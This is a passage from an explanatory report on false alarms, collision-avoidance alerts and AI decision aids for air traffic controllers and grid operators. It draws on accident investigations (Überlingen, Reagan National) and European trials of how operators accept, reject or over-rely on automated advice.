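Real conflicts are rare, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a conflict, and the system detects 95 percent of conflicts but also gives alerts for 1 percent of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters, it would detect 95 of the 100 conflicts and give false alarms for 999 of the 99,900 harmless encounters. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9 percent, would be for real conflicts.

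The table compares this system with a more sensitive one.

| Per 100,000 encounters | Original threshold | More sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection rate** | 95% | 99% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 1% | 3% |
| **Real conflicts missed** | 5 | 1 |
| **False alarms** | 999 | 2,997 |
| **Share of alerts that are real** | 9% | 3% |

The more sensitive threshold catches four more conflicts and adds 1,998 false alarms, or about 500 for each extra conflict. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm each error does. Let M be the harm from missing a conflict, F the harm from a false alarm and p the chance that a given encounter is a real conflict. Sounding the alert does less expected harm than staying silent when

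p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means that the alert should sound when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed conflict is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert should sound whenever the chance of a conflict exceeds one in 1,000. A sensibly designed system can therefore produce far more false alarms than correct alerts.

But the rule assumes that controllers respond to real alerts equally well at any threshold. Suppose they act on 95 percent of real alerts under the original threshold but only 90 percent under the more sensitive one, because they have heard so many false alarms. They would then act on about 90 of the 100 conflicts with the original system and 89 with the more sensitive one, even though it detects more of them.

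### The "cry wolf" hypothesis

Psychologists call this loss of response the "cry wolf" effect. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, review laboratory evidence for it. Early work by Bliss suggested that false alarms make people less likely to respond to an alert, while misses make them less willing to assume that all is well when there is no alert. Later experiments found that each kind of error affects both behaviours. In some studies, people who saw one aid make errors also lost trust in other aids that were working perfectly.

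Ruskin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Rein and colleagues, in which alerts that were more than 67 percent reliable improved performance. The system in the example above is right in 99 percent of encounters, although only 9 percent of its alerts are real, so the 67 percent figure does not mean that two-thirds of conflict alerts must be real. The system would be right in 99.9 percent of encounters if it never sounded. Rein and colleagues warned that they could not set one minimum for every kind of work.

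The most direct test in air traffic control found no cry-wolf effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at US en-route centres, using recorded flight tracks to judge whether each alert was true or false and how the controller responded. Forty-five percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Many controllers had already changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

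Separating true alerts from false ones was essential, because controllers can leave more alerts unanswered without trusting the system less. Suppose two centres each have 100 alerts, of which 30 are false at the first and 60 at the second. If controllers answer every true alert and no false ones, they leave 30 unanswered at the first centre and 60 at the second. Both groups have responded perfectly, but the totals alone could suggest that false alarms had doubled the controllers' distrust.

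The same problem affects a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysis that can look like evidence of widespread distrust. Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that most alerts drew no response. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the collision near Reagan National Airport, states that the analysis covered 607 conflict alerts from five en-route facilities and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. It reports that 44 percent of the terminal conflict alerts drew no response. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin give the same percentage for terminal facilities and 62 percent for en-route centres, but describe these as alerts that did not require a response.

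When a controller does not respond to an alert, researchers need further evidence to conclude that no response was needed. Some evidence supports that conclusion here. Many alerts were so brief that the controller must already have resolved the situation, or it had resolved itself. No operational errors or deviations occurred in the cases without a response. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert 67 percent of the time.

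These figures also help explain the estimate, quoted by the NTSB, that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts are nuisances. In terminal facilities, 44 percent of alerts drew no response. If controllers had already acted in 67 percent of the remaining 56 percent, that adds about 37.5 percentage points, for a total of 81.5 percent. The same calculation for en-route centres gives 87.5 percent. The estimate therefore seems to include real conflicts that the controller had already noticed. It measures the share of alerts that prompted no new action, so it is not comparable with the 45 percent of alerts that Wickens and colleagues classed as false.

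Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers. Another finding suggests that more false alarms do not always mean slower responses. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 91 percent of minimum safe altitude warnings in en-route centres, which sound when an aircraft may be too low, needed no intervention, compared with 62 percent of conflict alerts. Yet controllers tend to respond to the altitude warnings faster, apparently because they consider them more urgent.

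### When nearly every alert is false

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li report that three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded in a West African upper airspace from January to November 2023. The controllers judged 313 of them, or 99.4 percent, to be false.

| Aircraft involved | Alerts | Valid alerts |
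|---|---|---|
| **None** | 29 | 0 |
| **One** | 229 | 0 |
| **Two** | 57 | 2 |

Most of these alerts came from a technical fault rather than a cautious threshold. The system combined radar, which updated an aircraft's position every 5 to 12 seconds, with position reports that aircraft broadcast every second. When it failed to match the two sources, it displayed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. Other alerts occurred when controllers deleted an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace. The cost rule cannot justify these false alarms, because matching the tracks correctly would remove them without making the system miss any real conflicts.

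Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. About 73 percent said false alerts increased their workload, and 38 percent said false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic situation. Seven said they inhibited the alarms because there were so many, while the other 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it.

The seven controllers' answers are the clearest evidence of disuse in any of these studies. But the survey records only what they said they did, and two valid alerts in 11 months are far too few to show whether controllers would miss a real one. No incidents occurred during the study. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers may have relied on more accurate tools that warned of conflicts earlier.

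Wickens and colleagues' result therefore applies best to en-route centres where about half the alerts are real and controllers usually have time to notice a conflict themselves. It does not show that controllers would respond as well if almost every alert were false, or if they worked in an airport tower and had only seconds to act.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

In January 2025, the conflict alert at Reagan National sounded for a real emergency. The controller responded quickly, but asked a question and gave a brief instruction instead of issuing the standard safety alert.

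Radar data show that the alert began 26 seconds before the collision, when the airliner and the Army helicopter were 1.6 miles apart and converging. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter and spoke to the Army crew about six seconds later. Some accounts put his response at less than two seconds because they count from when the alert becomes audible on recordings of his transmissions. Six seconds is still fast compared with the results of a study cited by the NTSB, in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds, on average, to detect different abnormal events.

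When the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, someone aboard the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which kept the crew from hearing the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot asked to keep clear by eye, and the controller agreed 15 seconds before the collision. The crew had reported the airliner in sight, but the NTSB concluded that they had never positively identified it.

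The alert looked and sounded the same for every conflict and did not show which of the system's three calculations had triggered it. Some of these calculations used predicted paths and others used current positions. The system had issued five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes. Controllers told investigators that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had resolved a conflict.

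The airport's traffic made it hard for any alert to be informative. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and aeroplanes came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. None of these roughly 15,000 close passes ended in a collision. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by eye, with no minimum distance. An alert based mainly on closeness would therefore have sounded repeatedly for traffic following normal procedure.

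Earlier false alarms may have weakened the controller's response. The NTSB considered desensitisation a risk and recommended alerts that reflect the severity of a conflict. But the controller was also overloaded and used to relying on pilots' word, and the NTSB found that asking a question took less mental effort than issuing a full safety alert. Any of these could explain a weak response even if the controller took the alert seriously. The NTSB's statement of probable cause instead begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

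The airliner also had its own warning system, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that alerts pilots to look for another aircraft but doesn't recommend a manoeuvre. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which tells pilots to climb, descend or otherwise change their vertical speed.

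The airliner's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. They had been trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. They received no resolution advisory because TCAS blocks these below 900 feet during a descent, and the airliner was at about 450 feet.

Designers chose that limit to prevent nuisance alerts, because aircraft waiting on the ground had triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. In simulations of the accident, a newer system called ACAS Xa reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent when researchers allowed it to issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether lower limits would be safe. Researchers cannot determine that from one accident, which shows the benefit of an extra advisory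 but not how many unnecessary ones crews would receive close to the ground.

### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. TCAS had issued resolution advisories in both aircraft, but the Tupolev's crew followed a controller's instruction to do the opposite.

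Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the Zurich control centre did not notice the approaching loss of separation in time. One controller was working while another rested, which the company had tolerated at night for years. The centre's short-term conflict alert had gone down for maintenance at about 11 p.m., roughly half an hour before the collision, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

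Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet when the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member said, "It says climb", another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down", and the crew kept descending.

The Boeing's crew obeyed their advisory, which came 36 seconds before the collision. They switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and were descending at 1,500 feet a minute 12 seconds later. They then received a TCAS advisory to descend faster. Thirteen seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, they told Zurich that they were descending.

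Even at its initial rate of descent, the Boeing would have descended about 700 feet by the time of the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the aircraft would probably have missed each other, and a climb would have widened the gap. The machine advice was therefore correct, but the Tupolev's crew followed a mistaken human instruction instead.

However, they had no clear rule to follow. The BFU found the international regulations on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, incomplete and partly contradictory. It listed this among the systemic causes of the accident, along with the staffing practice in Zurich.

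### Why pilots must follow the onboard system

The BFU concluded that pilots' only procedure after a resolution advisory should be to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instruction. They should do so without delay and then tell the controller. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, EUROCONTROL holds that these advisories take precedence over everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

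One reason for the rule is that pilots have little time to act. BFU argued that checking with the controller or consulting other instruments could leave too little time for the manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew had 36 seconds, and needed 14 of them to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute.

The other reason is that the two aircraft have to move in different directions. When both have TCAS, the systems coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A crew that does the opposite of its advisory gives up its own protection and also moves in the same vertical direction as the crew that is obeying.

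Suppose each crew independently follows its advisory 90 percent of the time and otherwise does the reverse. The chance that exactly one crew does the reverse is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. If each complies 99 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent. To improve on its advisory, a crew would have to know both that it was wrong and what the other crew was about to do. The Tupolev's crew did not know that the Boeing was descending on TCAS's instructions, and neither did the controller when he told them to descend.

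The rule allows for some false alarms from TCAS. The FAA acknowledges that TCAS can issue a resolution advisory when another aircraft is climbing or descending quickly but will level off 1,000 feet away, and pilots must obey that advisory too. An unnecessary change of altitude usually does little harm compared with a collision, so the cost rule favours obeying even if many advisories are unnecessary. Resolution advisories are also much rarer than conflict alerts. There were about 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National, shared among all the crews flying there, while a single controller received five conflict alerts in 18 minutes.

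Controllers could not follow a similar rule for current conflict alerts, which do not propose a manoeuvre to obey. Managers could require controllers to issue a safety alert to pilots every time a conflict alert sounded, but at Reagan National that would have meant urgent instructions every three or four minutes, mostly to aircraft in no danger. Each instruction could also have sent an aircraft towards other traffic. The FAA instead requires a safety alert when the controller judges that aircraft are unsafely close.

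Mandatory compliance also depends on designers preventing the system from giving dangerous advice. TCAS does not tell pilots to descend when they are close to the ground, so they do not have to weigh that danger in the few seconds available. But where designers block resolution advisories altogether, as they did at the height where the Reagan National collision occurred, crews must rely on the controller and their own eyes.

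## Recommended actions and why operators accept or reject them

Pilots must obey a TCAS resolution advisory, but air traffic controllers can usually accept, change or reject the advice they receive. A conflict often has several safe solutions, so a controller may reject good advice without making a mistake. This makes it hard to tell whether controllers are responding to the quality of the advice or to how closely it matches their own plan.

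### From a conflict to an advisory

TAPAS, a European research project, built a conflict-resolution assistant and connected it to the control system that Spanish controllers use. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe how the assistant works in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. Every 30 seconds, the software receives new radar positions and flight plans and projects each flight ten minutes ahead. The projection follows the flight plan unless the aircraft has strayed from it, in which case the software projects the aircraft's actual course. It then looks for pairs of aircraft that would come closer together than the required distance.

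For each conflict, the software considers turns of 10 or 20 degrees, speed changes of 7 knots, altitude changes and shortcuts to a later point on the route. The TAPAS team trained the software on 2019 flights through the Barcelona centre's airspace and the instructions controllers gave those flights.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying at 480 knots towards the point where their paths cross. The first is 64 nautical miles west of that point and heading east, and the second is 66 miles south of it and heading north. The table shows how close they would come if the controller gave the second aircraft various instructions now and left them in force.

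| Instruction to the second aircraft | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1.4 miles |
| **Slow down by 7 knots** | 2.1 miles |
| **Turn 10 degrees right and pass in front** | 6.6 miles |
| **Turn 10 degrees left and pass behind** | 9.4 miles |

Either turn solves the conflict, but slowing down does not. Which turn the software ranks first depends on its designers' priorities. The left turn gives a wider margin, but the right turn may be shorter if the aircraft's next waypoint lies to the north-east.

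The TAPAS software lists the options in a table, ranked by how likely they are to solve the conflict. It shows the aircraft involved, the time left, the predicted closest distance and a severity score above the table. The team first put this display on a second screen, then moved it to the radar screen so that controllers did not have to look away from the traffic. Controllers said they would rather see one solution by default and look up others when they wanted them.

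### Why checking an advisory takes work

An advisory can add to a controller's work. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, explains that controllers must read the advisory and compare it with their own solution, as well as devising that solution.

Suppose a controller needs 10 seconds to plan how to resolve a conflict, 4 to read an advisory and 5 to compare it with the plan. Using the advisory then raises the total from 10 seconds to 19. If the controller instead reads the advisory without making a plan first and spends 3 seconds judging whether it looks safe, the total is 7 seconds. The advisory saves time only because the controller skips making a plan, which would have provided an independent check.

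*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports that experienced controllers in ARTIMATION, another European project, consistently used their own solution as the benchmark for the machine's, while students gave both equal standing. When the two solutions differed, some participants reconsidered or began to doubt their own. Most saw little use for the advice when only two aircraft were in conflict, but thought it could help with three or more. As aircraft are added, devising a plan becomes harder much faster than reading one, because the number of pairs to keep apart rises from one with two aircraft to ten with five.

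An advisory can also steer controllers towards one type of solution. In MAHALO, the project that CORDIS summarises, each advisory changed the path of only one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. Experienced controllers in ARTIMATION similarly objected that the algorithm tended to change as few flights as possible, whereas they sometimes spread changes over several flights to avoid penalising one too heavily.

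### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers in the MUFASA project tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving conflicts, a match called strategic conformance. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the main experiment. Sixteen experienced controllers first solved simulated conflicts by hand. About three weeks later, they handled the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. In fact, half of the advisories were replays of the controller's own solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The researchers had rotated the traffic pattern and renamed the waypoints, and controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

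| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| **Average response time** | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Since the colleagues' solutions also worked, the lower acceptance rate probably reflects preference more than safety. But controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions (61 of 256, according to TU Delft's project summary *MUFASA 2*). The instructions may have contributed to the rejections, because the researchers told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find their own solutions.

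*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined why controllers accept or reject automated advice, using 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. The researchers first tested whether controllers were inconsistent by having each one solve the same conflict four times. Ten followed the same general approach every time, such as always turning one aircraft to pass behind the other, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Seven consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other, yet when all 14 were later asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that solution. Advice that replays a controller's earlier solution may therefore differ from what that controller wants on another day.

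A second possible reason was prejudice against machines. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a human colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, so the experiment could not reveal a difference. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers used the nine trainees to test a third possibility, that controllers had not understood the advice. The trainees said a display with more information about nearby aircraft helped them understand it, but they did not accept more of it. Inconsistency remains the most plausible explanation, although the researchers could not confirm it.

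Traffic volume affected acceptance about as much as whose solution was recommended. In the main MUFASA experiment, controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0 percent in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have fully evaluated the advice.

High conformance can also reproduce the controller's mistakes. If a controller failed to notice a third aircraft when first solving a conflict, a replay of that solution contains the same mistake. An adviser that always agrees with the controller can save time, but it makes the same errors, so the two cannot achieve complementarity. Westin warns that conformance can increase trust regardless of how well a system performs, and says that designers should treat this as an ethical question.

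Westin, Borst and Hilburn nevertheless suggested introducing new tools with high conformance, then gradually moving their advice towards better solutions as controllers came to trust them. This might stop controllers from rejecting a good tool before they had learned what it could do. But their trust would be based on advice that resembled their own solutions, which is little evidence of whether they should follow the tool when its advice differs.

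### MAHALO: three models and three displays

The MAHALO team asked whether an AI adviser should imitate controllers, explain itself or do both. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35 operational controllers in two countries took part. The main results are in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues), which reports 34 participants and analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

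Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and gave advisories for two of those conflicts. The advisories came from three models. A personal model imitated the individual controller, a group model imitated all the participants, and an "optimal" model was meant to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, without using the controllers' solutions.

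The researchers also varied transparency. The simplest display showed only a line for the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The third also explained the advice in text, including the model's target distance between the two aircraft as they passed. Every controller saw all nine combinations of model and display for both conflicts.

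No model was the favourite in every case.

| | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Optimal model's target distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy, first conflict** | Optimal | 6.6 miles |
| **Italy, second conflict** | Depended on the display | 7.7 miles |
| **Sweden, first conflict** | Personal and optimal | 10.7 miles |
| **Sweden, second conflict** | Personal and group | 10.5 miles |

One reason is that the optimal model differed between the two countries. In Italy, its advice came early, with a fairly narrow target gap, while in Sweden it came later, with a wider one. The researchers had given the model different options in each country, so "optimal" meant the best result within the limits they had chosen.

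The personal models also matched the controllers' choices imperfectly. There was too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers had varied their choices across those six attempts. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimal model's advice as closer to their own choices than their personal model's advice was. Because the personal models did not reliably provide conformance, the mixed results do not show that conformance is unimportant.

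Transparency had no significant overall effect. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favourably when the display showed more information. To find out why, Westin and colleagues grouped the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimal model's target.

With more information, controllers whose preferred separation was close to the model's target generally responded to the optimal advice as well or better, while those whose preference was further away generally responded less well. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation, the median controller in the closer group kept the recommended separation exactly, while the median controller in the further group changed it by 2.57 miles. The explanation showed the model's target, so controllers could more easily see that they would have chosen a different distance.

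This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only seven or nine controllers, and the researchers made many comparisons, most of which were not statistically significant. The groups were also sometimes similar. In the second Italian conflict, controllers less than 1.0 mile from the target counted as close and those more than 1.1 miles away as far.

A later European project, JARVIS, has compared advice learned from controllers with advice based on expert rules. Eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked with both kinds of advice and with a tool that only detected conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. When the article appeared, the organisers said it was too early to give results.

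### When an explanation is worth reading

The TAPAS controllers cared more about whether the advice worked than about why the software gave it. They tended to accept a solution they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. They said more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they could usually judge the situation from experience and had little time to read. Valle and colleagues concluded that explanations are more useful in training.

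TAPAS also tested an assistant for flow managers, who plan a day ahead and have more time. The assistant looked for sectors where traffic would exceed capacity by 10 percent and proposed delaying flights or capping their altitude. A second model, trained to imitate the first, explained each decision as a series of branching choices. These explanations are easier to follow than the original model, but they may be wrong where the second model fails to match the first.

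Even with more time, flow managers found some of the detail unnecessary. They wanted to know how a plan would affect each sector, but the software showed its effect on each flight. They also had to accept or reject the whole plan, even if they objected to only one part. They already trusted EUROCONTROL's algorithm for allocating delays because it reliably solved the problem, although they could not see how it worked.

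These findings come from three-day trials that relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions. They are better evidence of what operators wanted than of which display led to better decisions. What users want can also depend on their experience, as the ARTIMATION trial suggests. It compared three ways of showing the same kind of advice to 11 experts and 10 students:

- The "black box" showed the recommended paths and instructions, with no reasons.
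- The "heat map" added areas where the aircraft could fly safely and areas where they would come into conflict.
- The "storyboard" showed the solution step by step, along with an alternative and the consequences of waiting.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six students also chose it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. The more elaborate displays did not improve understanding. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated their understanding of how the software produced the advice at 4.0 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, but these differences could be due to chance. Trust did not differ significantly between displays either.

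The experts may have preferred the black box partly because it resembled the tools they already knew. They appeared to react more favourably to the storyboard on a measure based on brain activity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants dealt with one conflict at a time and had up to a minute to study each display. The heat map and storyboard would have been harder to use in a busy sector. Controllers also worried that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen.

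Some students liked the heat map because it let them find their own solution. Maastricht's upper-airspace control centre has used a display based on a similar idea since 2024. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) explain in *Solution space path planning* that such displays show which actions are possible and safe and leave the choice to the controller. Controllers therefore do not have to weigh a machine's plan against their own, but they often do not choose the most efficient option. Zou and colleagues have developed an algorithm that can find a conflict-free path in about 3 milliseconds, fast enough to test alternatives instantly, but they have not yet tested it with controllers.

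### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Controllers can also judge a machine by watching it work. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has developed two agents that issue instructions to simulated aircraft. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon plans the paths of several aircraft together and looks for the most efficient combination. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports what controllers said as they watched both agents.

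For each aircraft, the display highlighted the other traffic that limited what the agent could safely do with it. It also showed Falcon's planned paths and a list of each agent's recent instructions.

The highlighting helped controllers diagnose some errors. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and so gained one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. Without the highlighting, they would have seen an unnecessary instruction but might not have known what prompted it.

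The controllers could not work out why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route, although they could tell this was poor practice. Falcon's display gave them more information, but they found its plans harder to interpret because each plan depended on those for several other aircraft.

Procter and colleagues found that controllers could consider an agent safe and understand what it was doing, but still not trust it. They expected it to do more than keep aircraft separated. An agent that keeps an aircraft on assigned headings longer than necessary may never cause a conflict, but a controller working with it would have to keep track of that aircraft and eventually send it back to its route. Distrusting such an agent is a reasonable judgement about the quality of its work. Controllers also became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake.

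However, some of the controllers' standards may be habits that a machine does not need to share. If Falcon found an unfamiliar plan that was safe, saved fuel and required fewer instructions, it would be under-reliance to reject it just because no controller would work that way. Comparing workload, delay and separation under Falcon's plan and the controller's would help to distinguish useful standards from habits.

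The study was small and intended to improve the design. Procter and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. The controllers watched and commented but did not accept or reject advice during live work, and the agents' competence was formally tested separately. The study therefore helps to explain distrust but cannot show how common it is.

### Advice for a congested grid

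A power line is congested when it carries more electricity than it safely can, or would if another part of the grid failed. Operators can often relieve it by opening or closing switches in substations, which changes the route the power takes. This usually costs much less than paying power plants to change their output, but the number of combinations is very large. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and a computer that took a tenth of a second to check each one would need 29 hours to check them all.

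*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a system that recommends switching actions to operators at TenneT, a Dutch grid company, either a day ahead or during the day. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. The tool offers several options with evidence for and against each, whereas the TAPAS controllers wanted to see one by default. An operator planning for the next day has more time to compare options than a controller with only a few minutes.

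Engineers from TenneT and the French grid company RTE have also helped to design an assistant for managing congestion in real time. In the proposal described by Mussi and colleagues, it would recommend actions and learn from operators' responses. They also suggest giving operators the overall aim along with the steps. For example, the aim might be to reduce the load in a region by 20 percent, and the steps might be to start local generators and reroute power. An operator could then reject a step but keep the aim.

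An operator can check such advice only until the deadline for deciding, which depends on the action's lead time. The overloaded line that will disconnect automatically at 14:30 is again an example.

| Action | Lead time | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Change power plants' output** | 20 minutes | 14:10 |
| **Switch connections** | 5 minutes | 14:25 |
| **Discharge a battery** | 1 minute | 14:29 |

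At 14:00, the assistant recommends switching connections. The operator seems to have 25 minutes to check the advice. But if the switching might not work and the battery is too small to solve the problem, the operator needs to know the result by 14:10, while there is still time to change the plants' output. The switching must therefore start by 14:05:

last time to decide with a fallback = last time to decide for the fallback − lead time of the first action

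The need for a fallback cuts the time available for checking from 25 minutes to five. An assistant that showed only 14:25 would encourage the operator to wait too long. The assistant also needs to account for whether each action is available, since some equipment has to cool down before operators can switch it again.

<br>

Acting early can also waste money, because the forecast congestion may never occur. If preventing it today costs €20,000 and dealing with it tomorrow would cost €100,000, acting today is cheaper on average only if the chance of congestion is above 20 percent. An operator who rejects an early recommendation may therefore agree with the proposed action but think the chance is below that threshold, or want to wait for a better forecast. These reasons are lost if the operator's response is recorded only as "rejected".

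Much of the published work on these assistants proposes or tests software. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that showing evidence for several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they give this as a reason for the design, not as a measured effect on operators. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well congestion-management agents cope with disruption. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes controlling a simulated grid in a benchmark from AI4REALNET, the European project behind the work by Mussi, Leyli-abadi and their colleagues. Such benchmarks can test whether an agent finds good actions, but they cannot show whether an operator with five minutes to decide would notice that a recommendation was wrong.

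Operators may face practical obstacles before the question of trust arises. A report from NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that existing software for optimising grid connections was too slow for use during the day and had interfaces too basic for control rooms. Operators may ignore such a tool because they can't get a usable answer from it in time.

### Is acceptance a good goal?

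A good explanation should make operators more likely to accept sound advice and less likely to accept bad advice, so it could raise or lower the overall acceptance rate. Yet designers often treat a high rate as a sign of success. Suppose a machine gives 100 advisories, 90 sound and 10 faulty, and its designers try three displays.

| | Sound advice accepted | Faulty advice accepted | Overall acceptance |
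|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain display** | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| **Display that reveals faults** | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83% |
| **Persuasive display** | 88 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 98% |

The second display has the lowest acceptance rate but prevents seven of the nine errors that operators make with the first. A company that wanted the highest acceptance rate would choose the third, with which operators follow every faulty advisory. This is a real danger, because Westin, Borst and Hilburn cite research in which well-designed explanations increased trust but also hid the automation's errors.

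MAHALO cannot show which of these patterns its displays produced, because the team discussed bad advice only as a thought experiment and did not compare how controllers responded to sound and deliberately faulty advisories. Controllers who rejected the optimal model's advice often did so because they preferred a different distance between aircraft, which does not mean the advice was wrong.

A better trial would include faulty advisories and report separately how many sound and faulty ones operators accepted. Researchers would probably have to create the faults themselves. MAHALO's 32 controllers each responded to 18 advisories, 576 in total. If 1 percent had been faulty by chance, that would have been about six, too few to compare nine combinations of model and display.

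Researchers would also have to separate faulty advice from advice that is safe but different from what the operator would have done. When a controller replaces a safe advisory with an equally safe plan, the main loss is the time spent making the plan, which can still matter. A controller with several conflicts to solve may do better to accept a workable solution than to look for a slightly better one, and a tool that controllers nearly always reject adds to their work without helping them.

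Near-total acceptance is the right goal for TCAS, because pilots have only seconds to act and the systems in the two aircraft coordinate their instructions. Neither condition usually applies to a conflict eight minutes away or to tomorrow's grid congestion. In those cases, operators have time to reject faulty advice if they can recognise it.

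## Failures that operators miss when automation usually works

An operator can reject faulty advice only after noticing that something is wrong with it. Automation that seldom fails gives operators little reason to look for faults and little experience of dealing with them, so operators may become less useful as a backup as the tool becomes more reliable.

### How reliability weakens the backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early account of this problem. It dealt mainly with factories and other process plants, where automatic controls did the routine work and operators watched for faults and took over when they occurred.

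Suppose a conflict-resolution tool gives one faulty advisory in 1,000, and a controller receives 20 advisories a shift. The controller will see a faulty one about once every 50 shifts. If checking each advisory takes five seconds, finding one fault takes about 83 minutes of checking. With a tool that is wrong one time in ten, it would take 50 seconds.

Operators can reasonably check a reliable tool less often. Researchers call it "complacency" when operators monitor automation too little because it has worked well in the past. Less checking becomes over-reliance when the harm from missed faults outweighs the benefit of the time saved.

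Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so telling operators to stay alert does not solve the problem. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings at intervals to keep their attention on the plant, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

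Operators who only monitor a system also have less of what psychologists call situation awareness, which is knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. Someone controlling a plant by hand remembers recent decisions and what they should lead to. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over when automation fails must act before building up that knowledge.

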